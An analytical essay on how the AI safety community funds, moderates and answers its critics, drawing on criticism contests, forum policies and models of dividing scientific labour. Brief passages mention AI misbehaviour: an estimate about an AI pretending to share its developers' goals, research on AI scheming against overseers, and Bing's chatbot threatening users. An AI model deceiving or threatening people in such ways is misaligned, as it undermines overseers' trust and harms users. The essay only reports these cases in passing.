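In 2022 the effective altruism movement paid people to criticize it. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad invited critiques in *Announcing a contest*, with money from a program of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The contest drew 341 entries and awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. Alex Bates won the largest prize, $25,000, for showing that the charity evaluator GiveWell gave too little attention to uncertainty in its estimates. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a critical review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

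The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that the contest would reward criticism of effective altruism's tactics but not of its foundations. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organizers took for granted, among them utilitarianism, quantification, and the movement's belief in itself. He objected especially to the request for "constructive and action-relevant" entries, arguing that organizations often silence people by telling them not to report a problem until they have a solution. The judges gave his essay an honorable mention worth $1,000. A forum writer later counted only four entries among the 31 winners that criticized effective altruism itself.

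Another entry warned that the movement had a conflict of interest in its favorable treatment of Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, although one judge recommended it afterward. In November 2022 his company collapsed amid accusations of fraud. The judges couldn't have known this would happen, and the entry hadn't predicted it. But the episode illustrates how hard it is for a movement to pick out its most important critics in advance.

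In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest about its own beliefs. It asked entrants for the probability that someone would develop AGI by 2043, or the probability that, if someone developed AGI by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). Of the 135 people or teams that entered, six shared $225,000 (Schukraft 2023). Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

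The winners were mostly skeptics. David Wheaton put the chance that an AI would by default pretend to share its developers' goals at less than 1 percent. Basil Halperin and two colleagues, who won one of the two $50,000 first prizes, based their argument on interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Since long-term rates were low, either the markets were badly wrong or such an AI was not coming soon.

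Most of the complaints were that the judges had been too kind to the skeptics. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest rate argument and couldn't see why it had won. Zach Stein-Perlman thought one winning essay's method was doomed, and worried that readers would trust it because a prestigious funder had chosen it. Ted Sanders observed that five of the six winners were about risk, which disappointed people who had written about when AGI would arrive. When a reader asked how much the funder had changed its mind, Schukraft said that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that a contest designed to find challenges would naturally select people more skeptical than the judges.

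Open Philanthropy paid $300,000 for arguments that its main worry was exaggerated, which is strong evidence that it didn't simply punish disagreement. But for both questions, entrants had to estimate the probability of something the funder already considered important. Someone who thought AGI was a confused idea, or that discrimination by existing software mattered more, would have struggled to enter.

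Prizes are also weak support. Entries to the AI contest earned about $1,700 on average, and entries to the earlier one about $350. That might pay for a few evenings of an employed person's time, but it will not fund anyone to work on an unpopular theory for three years, which is what defenders of agent foundations are asking for.

### Disagreement inside the field

Some people inside AI safety sympathized with the skeptics who won prizes. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, which revealed more opposition to standard views than its author expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions, or people gradually losing their influence.

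When asked about the field's mistakes, interviewees mentioned relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, and driving people away with extreme views. Some thought the field had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, while others thought it had been wrong to call for a pause.

The author looked for a variety of opinions, so the sample can't show how common any of them is. The interviewees all took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about how AI could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. Interviewing Narayanan and Kapoor would have widened the range of views considerably. Many interviewees criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond.

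### Who pays for what

Nobody appears to publish current totals that separate agent foundations, empirical safety work, skeptical research and AI ethics. The available figures cover different periods and overlapping subjects.

Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for work on risks from AI up to December 2021, though not all of it was for existential risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. That total includes governance and training as well as technical research. Resolution's $160 million came later.

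It isn't clear how much of this reaches agent foundations. Independent theorists have often relied on small grants. According to a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, EA Funds is closing one of their usual sources, the Long-Term Future Fund, and opening a Transformative AI Fund that will concentrate on technical safety and governance. Agent foundations could still qualify under either category, but it isn't guaranteed any funding.

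No one has added up the funding for skeptical research. Besides the $300,000 in prizes, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute in December 2022. The institute studies forecasting in general and isn't committed to skepticism, so only part of that money could count as funding for skeptical research.

AI ethics has other patrons. In October 2025 a group of foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program that covers education, work, democracy and the arts as well as research on AI's harms. AI ethics is therefore hard to describe as lacking rich supporters, but the program is little guide to how much a researcher auditing welfare software can expect to receive.

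Insiders also complain about Open Philanthropy, the main alignment funder. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. In the interview *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (introduced by TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy's main donor became more worried about his reputation around 2023, and that its staff could then support only projects that were obviously safe for the donor's reputation. If Habryka is right, a critic who lost a grant might have lost it for reasons unrelated to the criticism, and unusual projects would have suffered whichever side they were on.

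### Getting past the moderators

A newcomer with a theory of everything is harder to tolerate than a critic with a post at Oxford. LessWrong gets many such newcomers. Its guide for new users, written by the site's lead administrator, calls LessWrong "a pretty particular place" that tries to keep a culture unusual for the web.

Moderators read newcomers' first contributions before accepting them. They ask newcomers to state a post's audience and main point in about three sentences. They also advise people to learn the background to a discussion, give their reasons, make concrete predictions, and say what would change their minds.

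In 2023 a surge of new users led the team to consider stricter limits. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one member suggested limiting newcomers to one comment a day and one post a week, then raising the limits if readers liked what they wrote. The team also wanted its decisions to be "transparent and inspectably fair", so it created a public list of rejected content. *Rejected Content Section* explains the list and the standard reasons for rejection. Few journals do anything like this, and it lets people read rejected work even though the author has lost an audience.

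In one of the standard messages, moderators tell an author that the post has features they associate with crackpots. They add that it may still be fine, but nobody has time to check, because evaluating a complicated speculative theory takes hours and most such theories are wrong.

Chatbots made this problem worse. A person can now use one to write 40 fluent pages on consciousness or alignment in a weekend, and be told by the chatbot that they are important. In March 2025 LessWrong told authors using AI that they should spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they hadn't checked or didn't understand. It also began rejecting newcomers' posts that relied heavily on AI. A newer policy requires authors to set AI-written text apart from their own. The Effective Altruism Forum chose a looser approach, asking authors to disclose AI use and making weak posts less visible.

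These rules set roughly four conditions for entry, whatever a theory claims: the author must state the point early, know the existing arguments, say what would count against the theory, and understand every sentence of it. Most of these conditions resemble Feyerabend's test for cranks, except that they are applied to a text rather than a career.

The rule on AI-written text is the weakest part. It treats how a text was produced as a sign of its quality, and that sign is getting less reliable as AI gets better at mathematics. If a newcomer's theorem has passed a computer check, a moderator can quickly verify the mathematics, though not its relevance, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

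Among early work in agent foundations, "Logical Induction" would have met these conditions. It states its definition and main result at the start, discusses earlier work, and gives proofs that an expert can check. It is less clear that the field's first work would have met them. Before Eliezer Yudkowsky published his "timeless decision theory" in 2010, he told readers that he had such a theory, that explaining it would take a long series of posts, and that this wasn't his priority unless someone let him write a doctoral thesis on it. If a stranger announced a new theory this way today, the announcement would probably end up on the list of rejected posts.

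Yudkowsky had founded the site and written hundreds of essays that readers could judge him by. Even without his name, the finished paper would have had a fair chance because, though long, it worked through the existing theories and the cases where he thought they failed. So LessWrong's rules are hardest on ideas in their first, unfinished form, and do not discriminate against agent foundations as a subject. Under the pluralist defense, people should be most patient with ideas at that stage.

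The rules leave newcomers a way to improve. *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained about a rejected post. A reader replied that the thoughts in it seemed "pretty scattered". The reply is unpleasant to hear, but it gives a reason, and that reason would apply equally to a scattered post by an orthodox author.

### Too pessimistic for the pessimists

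Some outsiders say that safety forums reject them for taking the danger too seriously. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* (funnyfranco, 2025) argues that competition between companies and countries makes extinction by AI inevitable. It says the alignment community lets people say that the problem is hard, and even that humanity might not survive, but treats anyone who says it is already too late as a crank or a defeatist. It blames incentives, arguing that people don't get grants for saying the work is hopeless.

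The essay also uses the pluralist defense, including the example of the long neglect of neural networks. If scarce evidence exempts agent foundations from early tests, it also exempts this essay.

But the excuse covers working on the idea, and funnyfranco wants people to accept the idea. funnyfranco calls the logic clean and the conclusion clear, and attributes much of the disagreement to discomfort and career incentives. That explanation could be used to dismiss any objection. The essay is also inconsistent about how certain extinction is. funnyfranco calls it inevitable, then gives survival a slim chance and hopes that a new consensus could still achieve something.

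The charge of exclusion is mostly wrong if it means that such essays aren't tolerated. The Effective Altruism Forum published the essay, and anyone can read it there, though its score is –5. funnyfranco concedes that nobody will stop people from publishing such things. Extreme pessimism alone doesn't make someone an outcast either, since Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in the title of their book and remain among the best-known people in the field. Their claim is conditional, though, and they think people can still avoid the disaster by not building the machine. A community organized around preventing a disaster is probably biased against people who say that nobody can prevent it.

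The low score doesn't show whether that bias was responsible, since readers may have disliked the conclusion, the argument, or being told that they were cogs in a machine.

### A separate world

Transformer argues more broadly that AI safety has built its own institutions and so escapes the scrutiny that other sciences get. Researchers train in the field's own programs, live on grants from a small group of donors, and publish on their own forums. Many are also friends, housemates or partners of people at the AI companies. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so in this case it paid for criticism of the network it supports.

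The separation stems partly from how universities treated the field. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel when they meet someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers were then the outsiders, and when academics didn't give them a hearing, they set up their own places to work.

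That history explains the separate institutions better than it justifies their present rules. The Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to LessWrong, admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write for those venues, and were too busy.

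After choosing people for a new research team, Altair told Transformer that hiring someone familiar is easy, but that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and needs vetting. Favoring familiar people isn't malicious, and anyone with 200 applications and a week to read them would be tempted to do it. But it gives well-connected applicants an advantage unrelated to their ideas, which fits poorly with Altair's own pluralism.

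Insularity can also affect results. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its overseers, to attempts half a century ago to teach apes language. Those researchers badly wanted the apes to talk and read too much into their signs. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern but cautions that a small group of people who expect rogue AI may see it too readily. Reviewers who don't share that expectation are the obvious remedy, but a closed forum has fewer of them.

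In reply, one Transformer reader pointed out that UK AISI had courted traditional academics with a conference and a £15 million grant round, which attracted twice as many worthwhile projects as it could fund. The reader also said that most participants in MATS, a large training program for alignment researchers, publish at mainstream conferences, and that the *AI 2027* team had worked closely with Narayanan and Kapoor. Another reader called the criticism a few years out of date, since recruiters now look well beyond the old circles, and doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison.

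These replies are strong on recruitment and publishing but weaker on funding, because new organizations with different aims can still depend on the same donor. The comparison with universities is fair, since academic reviewers also favor people they know and dislike work that challenges their own. But universities have many independent departments and funders, so someone who loses an argument in one place can try another. Based on the calculation about five funders, having these alternatives may matter more than whether any single reviewer is open-minded.

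MATS has responded publicly to outside criticism. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* urged the program, then called SERI MATS, to teach more philosophy of science, arguing that a field without an agreed theory needs people who can judge methods. One reader called the letter "just wrong". An organizer replied at length, describing workshops on research strategy and individual advice for participants, and the critic found that the program already did most of what the letter asked for. The organizer declined to add the ethical theory that the critic favored, but was open to hosting a seminar on it. The program took the critic seriously but changed very little of its curriculum in response, which is reasonable for one letter from an outsider.

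### What a fair filter would also do

Suppose newcomers send a forum 1,000 posts, of which 5 percent are worth publishing, and regular members send 200, of which 50 percent are. A moderator judges all the posts without seeing the names and is right 90 percent of the time. The moderator accepts 45 of the newcomers' 50 good posts and mistakenly accepts 95 of their 950 bad ones, for a total acceptance rate of 14 percent. The rate for regular members is 50 percent. Newcomers would see favoritism, although a good post has the same chance of being accepted whoever wrote it.

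If the moderator were biased and accepted only 30 of the newcomers' 50 good posts, a third fewer good posts would get through than before. But the newcomers' overall acceptance rate would fall only from 14 percent to 12.5, which hardly anyone would notice. A rejection rate, whether high or normal, is therefore poor evidence of whether a moderator is biased.

Fair filtering for quality could have produced most of what outsiders complain about, including funnyfranco's score, the scattered post, and the many rejected theories on LessWrong. It could also explain some of the hostility to "Democratising Risk", if Rubi was right about the quality of its arguments. It would not explain an attempt to suppress the paper for fear of how donors would react, but that attempt remains an allegation, as does the claim that reviewers asked more of the paper than of orthodox work.

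The documented asymmetries are less dramatic. Newcomers to LessWrong face checks that established members don't, and the Alignment Forum admits only people whom existing members trust. Altair finds it easier to hire acquaintances. One donor supplies much of the money for alignment, and its contest for skeptics covered only the probabilities the donor cared about. Each asymmetry has an ordinary explanation, usually a shortage of time. All of them favor people the community already knows, few of whom are its critics, but none is a rule against the normal-technology view or AI ethics.

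To measure how much good work is lost this way, researchers would need a test that holds quality constant. They could use LessWrong's public list of rejected posts, remove the names from a sample, mix them with accepted posts by regular members, and ask judges from inside and outside the field to rate them all. If the judges rated many of the rejected posts as highly as the accepted ones, that would support the newcomers' complaint. An ethics conference could run the same test on the safety papers it rejects.

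## How one rule could divide support among rivals

A forum that judged outsiders fairly would publish more of their good work, but someone would still have to decide how many people and how much money each view should get. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of how a community should divide its effort, and these show how an even-handed rule would divide support among rivals that are not equally promising.

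### Putting everyone on the favorite

The best-known model is in Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning the evidence favors phlogiston by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the result. Each chemist has acted sensibly, but the community has put all its effort into a theory with only a 51 percent chance of being right.

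Kitcher thinks it can even be good for a few people to stay with a theory that looks clearly worse. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway, and drift turned out to be real.

To find the best division, Kitcher assigns each method a probability that it can succeed at all and, if it can, a probability of success that rises with the number of researchers. In an invented example, three research programs have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02 of being on the right track, and at most one of them is. With n researchers, a program on the right track succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−n/20). This probability is 63 percent with 20 researchers, 86 percent with 40 and 95 percent with 60, so each extra researcher adds less than the last.

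A funder with 100 researchers wants the values of a, b and c that add up to 100 and make this as large as possible:

0.6(1 − e^(−a/20)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−b/20)) + 0.02(1 − e^(−c/20))

Researchers are assigned one at a time, each to the program where they add most to the overall chance of success. The first 14 or so all go to the first program, because it is twice as likely to be right. By then, crowding has halved what another researcher adds there, so one would add just as much in the empty second program. After that the two programs grow together, with the first staying about 14 ahead, and they end up with 57 and 43. The third program gets nobody, because its first researcher would raise that chance by about 0.1 percentage points, while one more in the second program still adds 0.17.

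This division succeeds 83 percent of the time. Putting all 100 researchers on the favorite succeeds just under 60 percent of the time, and splitting them into equal thirds succeeds about 75 percent of the time.

With 200 researchers, the best division is about 94, 80 and 26. The third program gets its first researcher when the pool passes about 122, although nobody has changed their mind about the program. The same logic supports Rohin Shah's remark that a field of five shouldn't diversify and a field of a million should. A growing field can reasonably start funding ideas it was right to turn down when it was small.

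The rule is also harder to exploit than equal shares. If the first program registers as ten separate agendas, each with a 0.06 chance, its total rises only from 57 researchers to 62.

A newcomer's theory usually does much worse than the third program, because it is one of many. Suppose 200 newcomers have a combined chance of 0.02, or 0.0001 each. The pool would have to exceed 334 researchers before the rule gave any of them a full-time researcher. An hour of somebody's reading is a much smaller commitment than a full-time researcher, so it makes sense to read newcomers' work long before hiring them.

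Kitcher has a second curve for programs that achieve little until enough people join. On this curve, a program that needs 80 researchers to reach its full potential gets halfway there with 40 but less than 3 percent of the way with eight, the number of people the *Shallow review* listed under agent foundations. If agent foundations works like this, its present level of support is close to useless, and funders should pay for many more people or stop. But mathematicians often do well alone or in pairs, so the first curve probably fits the field better.

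### Whose probabilities

Suppose the first program is speculative alignment research and the second starts from the normal-technology view. A funder critical of alignment research might swap the two programs' probabilities, and the same rule would then give 43 researchers to the first and 57 to the second. Both funders would apply the rule consistently, so their disagreement would be about the probabilities rather than fairness.

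In this example, if the critic is right and the funder has used the wrong numbers, the chance of success falls only from 83 percent to 81 percent. Most of the benefit comes from putting a reasonable number of people on each program, which both sides would do.

Larger disagreements matter much more. Suppose each side gives its own program a 0.9 chance and the other 0.02. Each would put 88 researchers on its own program and 12 on the other, expecting to succeed 90 percent of the time. If the other side is right, that split would succeed only 42 percent of the time. A funder who can't tell which side is right could divide the researchers evenly and succeed 84 percent of the time either way, giving up six points from the best case to avoid the 42 percent outcome.

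This is the best argument I can find in the models for giving rivals real support instead of a token grant. But it assumes that both sides' probabilities deserve equal weight. Someone still has to decide whose confidence counts, because if a funder gave equal weight to everyone who felt 90 percent sure, newcomers who claim to have complete solutions would take most of the budget.

### One problem or several

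Kitcher's main example is a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of one molecule and will recognize the answer when they see it. His general statement of the problem lets scientists have different goals and judge the evidence differently. He then assumes both differences away because they complicate the problem.

In the dispute over AI, both differences are central. An auditor of welfare software and a theorist of agency work on different problems. To compare their programs, a funder has to multiply each one's chance of success by the value of what it would achieve, and this value can easily outweigh everything else. If solving the first program's problem is worth 100 times as much as solving the second's, the first program gets every researcher until the pool passes 106. Even with the critic's probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, it gets 89 out of 100.

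A funder can use the model to divide researchers among solutions to one problem, but it can't use the model to choose between accounts of the problem until someone decides how much each problem matters. A sensible funder would make that judgment separately and openly, and would include people from the rival camps. It could then use something like Kitcher's rule to divide each problem's share of the support. If the funder makes a single ranking instead, its view of which problem matters most will determine nearly the whole ranking, but will look like a technical judgment about quality.

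### When waiting is expensive

Adam Shimi's reason for staying on one problem was urgency, and Kitcher's model of theory choice bears on this. Two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the first, the community gains u₁ if the theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community gives both theories a fair trial, it has a chance p of settling the matter correctly, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂, because some of the effort went to the loser. Dividing the work is better when

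p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the evidence favors one of two rivals by 60 to 40, and a fair trial has an even chance of settling the question. Dividing support is then better as long as the later answer keeps more than 40 percent of the value of an early one. If the evidence favors one rival by 90 to 10, the later answer would have to be worth 1.6 times the early one, so everyone should work on the favorite.

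Urgency therefore justifies uniformity in two cases: when the evidence already strongly favors one side, or when a slightly later answer would be nearly worthless. People who expect superintelligence within two years may think they are in the second case. But they can't also use the pluralist defense, which rests on the premise that the evidence is limited and the field needs time.

### Prizes and self-interest

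Kitcher finds that selfish scientists may divide their work better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever succeeds wins a prize, and everyone on the winning program has an equal chance of getting it. A program then becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded, because each member's chance of the prize shrinks. In the example with 100 researchers, people would stop switching programs when 72 were on one and 28 on the other, which gives an 81 percent chance of success. If all 100 chose the program most likely to succeed, the chance would be 60 percent.

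A LessWrong post, *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, objects that Kitcher oversimplifies his truth-seekers. When the evidence favors one theory 51 to 49, a person who cares about the truth would suspend judgment and look into both. The post adds that neglected ideas also attract curious people, because more is left to discover. This seems right about many scientists, and it makes Kitcher's pessimistic starting point less likely. A commenter doubted that the division matters at all, since supporters of rival theories often run the same experiments. Someone replied that people who think a meteor killed the dinosaurs dig in different places from people who blame volcanoes. AI research is more like the dinosaur case, since someone who expects AI to spread slowly studies how hospitals adopt it, while someone who expects a takeover studies deception in models.

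Self-interest helps divide researchers among rival programs only if the prize goes to whoever turns out to be right. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect this division. Where one donor pays for much of the work, researchers have a strong reason to choose the program the donor thinks will succeed. Their choices then reflect the donor's estimates of each program's chances, however competitive the researchers are.

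### How long to keep disagreeing

Kevin Zollman models a different danger, that a community drops a good idea after some bad luck. His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it about thirty years later and won a Nobel Prize.

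In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two treatments. Each scientist tests the one that looks better so far, hears the results of the colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their beliefs. But once everyone has stopped testing a treatment, nobody collects the data that could show it is the better one.

A simplified version shows why sharing fewer results can help. In it, a new treatment works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, and five groups each try the new one on 20 patients. If they pool their results, there is about a 13 percent chance that the new treatment cures fewer than 50 of the 100 patients and all five groups drop it. If each group looks only at its own patients, each has a 25 percent chance of being misled, but all five will be misled only about one time in a thousand. Some groups will be wrong for a while, but at least one will nearly always keep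 testing the better treatment.

Zollman found in 2010 that stubbornness can preserve diversity, as limited communication does. Scientists who start with strong opinions can hold them through early bad results, even when they see all of their colleagues' findings. But a community with both limited communication and strong opinions may never agree on the better treatment. He concluded that a community should aim for temporary diversity.

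In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested when limiting communication helps scientists. They found a benefit only where learning is hard, with few scientists, little data and two nearly equal options. In easier cases, more communication helps people reach the truth sooner.

Research on advanced AI looks like one of the hard cases, because the communities are small and the data are poor. That gives some support to letting alignment researchers, AI ethicists and Narayanan and Kapoor's followers work apart for a time. It gives much less support to working apart while holding very strong opinions, as some of them do. Zollman's model suggests that such groups should share their results or hold their views less strongly, and adversarial collaboration is one way to begin. The comparison is limited because the scientists in his model get new results every round, and communication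 can't help a group whose theory produces no results to share.

### Drawing lots

All of this assumes someone can estimate how promising a program is. In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, Shaw objects that Kitcher's model depends on predicting what research will find, and that people are bad at this where it matters most. He reports an analysis of 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in which novelty added 1.4 points to an application's score and significance added 6.7. He also cites studies in which separate panels barely agreed on which projects were good.

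Shaw's alternative combines Feyerabend with C. S. Peirce's idea of economy in research. Peirce noticed that discoveries get more expensive as a field matures. The chemist William Wollaston made important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand later chemists with elaborate equipment found less of interest. Shaw infers that funders can make reasonable predictions within an established program, where the next step resembles the last one, but can't predict the value of a new program, so he favors a lottery for new ones.

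In the usual design, a panel sorts the applications into three groups. Suppose there are 100 applications and money for 20. The panel funds the five best outright, rejects 55, and lets the other 40 draw lots for the remaining 15 grants. Shaw would have the panel remove only the cranks, perhaps 20 of the 100, and give each of the other 80 the same one-in-four chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one of its grant schemes since 2013, so the idea is practical.

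Barbara Goodwin, a critic of such schemes, points out that an application just below the line is about as good as one just above it, so excluding it seems unfair. Repeating the argument lowers the line until every application is in the draw. Shaw answers that few applicants are hard to classify as cranks or not. That may be true in medicine, but it is doubtful in AI safety, where respected people predict extinction and some newcomers with odd vocabularies may have a point. A lottery reduces the funder's bias among the applications in the draw, but not in deciding which applications enter it.

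Lotteries are also bad at sustaining work. A program that has to win a one-in-four draw three times in a row has a 1.6 percent chance of surviving. Shaw therefore wants a separate system for established programs, with decisions at each renewal and a gradual slowdown when results get scarce. In agent foundations, the paper on logical induction is ten years old, so researchers can hardly keep applying as beginners. Their work should probably go through the renewal system, where funders would ask what the last decade's theorems have made possible.

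Shaw admits that the evidence on the economics of research is too messy for concrete policy decisions. He also leaves open what to do about urgent science, which many alignment researchers think they are doing. In the meantime, a funder could run a cheap experiment by giving, say, 10 percent of its budget to a lottery for new ideas and comparing the winners with the projects its experts chose.

### Three entry conditions

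The models deal with support. An even-handed policy also has to cover toleration and influence, and the entry condition should rise with what the protection costs other people. One version would be:

| Protection | What the people who hold a view must do |
|---|---|
| Toleration | Not fake data or hide their sponsors, and not publish anything dangerous in itself, such as instructions for a weapon |
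| Support | State the claim so that an opponent can say what would count against it, answer the best objections, and name a result that would make them stop or change course |
| Influence | Meet the conditions for support, let independent people check the central claim, and have evidence that matches the cost of being wrong |

Tolerating a view requires no evidence that it is true. It also doesn't oblige any particular forum to publish the view, because readers' attention is limited and counts as a form of support. A view that meets the condition for support is eligible for a share, whose size depends on the view's promise, how many people already work on it, and perhaps luck.

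The last condition is the hardest to specify. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers a code that sorts claims into four tiers. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, keep a list of what they are unsure about, and disclose conflicts of interest. Empirical claims that steer research need a plan written in advance and full reporting, including of failures. A claim that some method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent team to reproduce it or try to break it. Claims used to justify releasing a system or making a governance decision have to meet the whole code.

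The principle behind this, which Navaie takes from aviation, is that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose a number for AI because nobody has the accident records to support one.

The code fits the pluralist defense well, because it leaves early theory mostly alone and sets stricter requirements when someone wants to act on it. But the principle from aviation is one-sided, because it requires stronger evidence from people who claim that something is safe and not from people who claim that it is dangerous. The top tier is more even-handed, because proposals to ban a technology and proposals to release one are both governance decisions. A symmetrical policy should use the top tier's wording for both.

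It would also require a big change in how alignment researchers work. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, only one person coded it, and a full study is still under way, but even this result makes it unlikely that independent checks are common. Navaie acknowledges that the code is also untested as a policy. One of its better ideas is to choose by lottery which important claims get an outside check, so that a laboratory can't avoid one by understating the importance of its strongest claims.

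### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that governments should hold a risk to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can stop governments from getting that evidence.

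They argue in part that the existing evidence is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate the group with worse jobs. A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.

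Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, such as releasing it. Process rules govern how developers do their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

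This distinction fits the three entry conditions. A process rule does less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, so it should need less evidence. It also doesn't depend on which view of AI is right, which is why both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse audits.

Casper and colleagues understate the difficulties. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but fifteen requirements would burden a small company more than Google. A registration system can also turn into a licensing system if officials start refusing registrations. The two sides are closer than the tone suggests, because Bommasani's group also wanted monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues do complain, though, that the group left the government's role vague.

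Opponents can use demands for evidence against both AI safety and AI ethics proposals. Casper and colleagues quote California politicians who opposed a safety bill because nobody had observed the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. They also quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center, who saw no need to act on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. An ethicist who welcomed the first argument would have trouble objecting to the second. Massive evidence is too high a standard for a rule that requires companies to test for discrimination, though it might be a fair one for a ban on hiring software.

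### The policy applied

Agent foundations easily earns toleration. Much of it also qualifies for support, because a theorem is a clear claim that a logician can check. Its researchers would have more trouble naming a result that would make them change course. They could promise, for instance, to drop a definition of "goal" if nobody had measured it in any real system within five years. Altair would probably object that the theory isn't about present systems, but could instead name a theoretical failure, such as a proof that no definition can have all the properties researchers want. The field has earned very little influence so far. No law should rest on logical induction, and I know of nobody who has proposed one. Even an impossibility theorem would need evidence that its assumptions describe machines that companies plan to build.

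Narayanan and Kapoor's view qualifies for support at least as clearly, because they have said what would show that they were wrong and they answer critics in public. Their influence should be judged one proposal at a time. Early warning systems and whistleblower protection are cheap and reversible, so they need little evidence. Advice to let companies release powerful models openly needs much more, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Proposals to restrict AI to a few licensed companies also need much more, because they could entrench power that is hard to take back. Under this policy, neither side can treat its own preference as the default.

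An audit that finds a 30 percent error rate for darker-skinned women can qualify for influence almost immediately. Another team can repeat it in a week, and there is a specific remedy, to stop using the program until it works. Under the common rule, AI ethics should therefore get more influence today than agent foundations, but only for its audits. An ethicist who predicts that automation will permanently concentrate power, or says that talk of superintelligence weakens regulation, is making the same kind of claim as alignment theorists and should meet the same conditions.

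A newcomer who announces a solution to alignment can publish it on a personal site whatever its quality. To get more than a few minutes of an expert's time, the newcomer has to translate the private vocabulary and say what would refute the solution. A newcomer who does this and answers the first serious objection should be able to enter a lottery for a small grant. This is a better offer than most newcomers get now, and it takes very little of the field's time and money. The solution gets no influence until other people have tried to break it, but a few months of checking won't hurt it if it really is complete.

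Industry-funded doubt is the hardest case, because the same money can pay for a real hypothesis and for stalling. Under this policy, the sponsor's identity must be public but doesn't disqualify the research. Ronald Fisher's genetic theory of smoking deserved a test no matter who was paying him, though it didn't also need public money. In Kitcher's model, the value of adding a researcher to a program depends on how many it already has, so a funder should include those paid by companies in its count. The same rules should apply to alignment researchers with rich donors.

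How much influence doubters get should depend on whether they offer a rival explanation or only ask for more studies. Casper and colleagues print a cancer doctor's 1965 plea for more evidence beside a very similar one about AI from 2024. The similarity proves little, since people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is bad. A demand for more studies deserves less weight if the person making it won't say what result would be enough. The criteria for harmful dissent can help in judging these demands, but only in fields that have agreed standards to violate.

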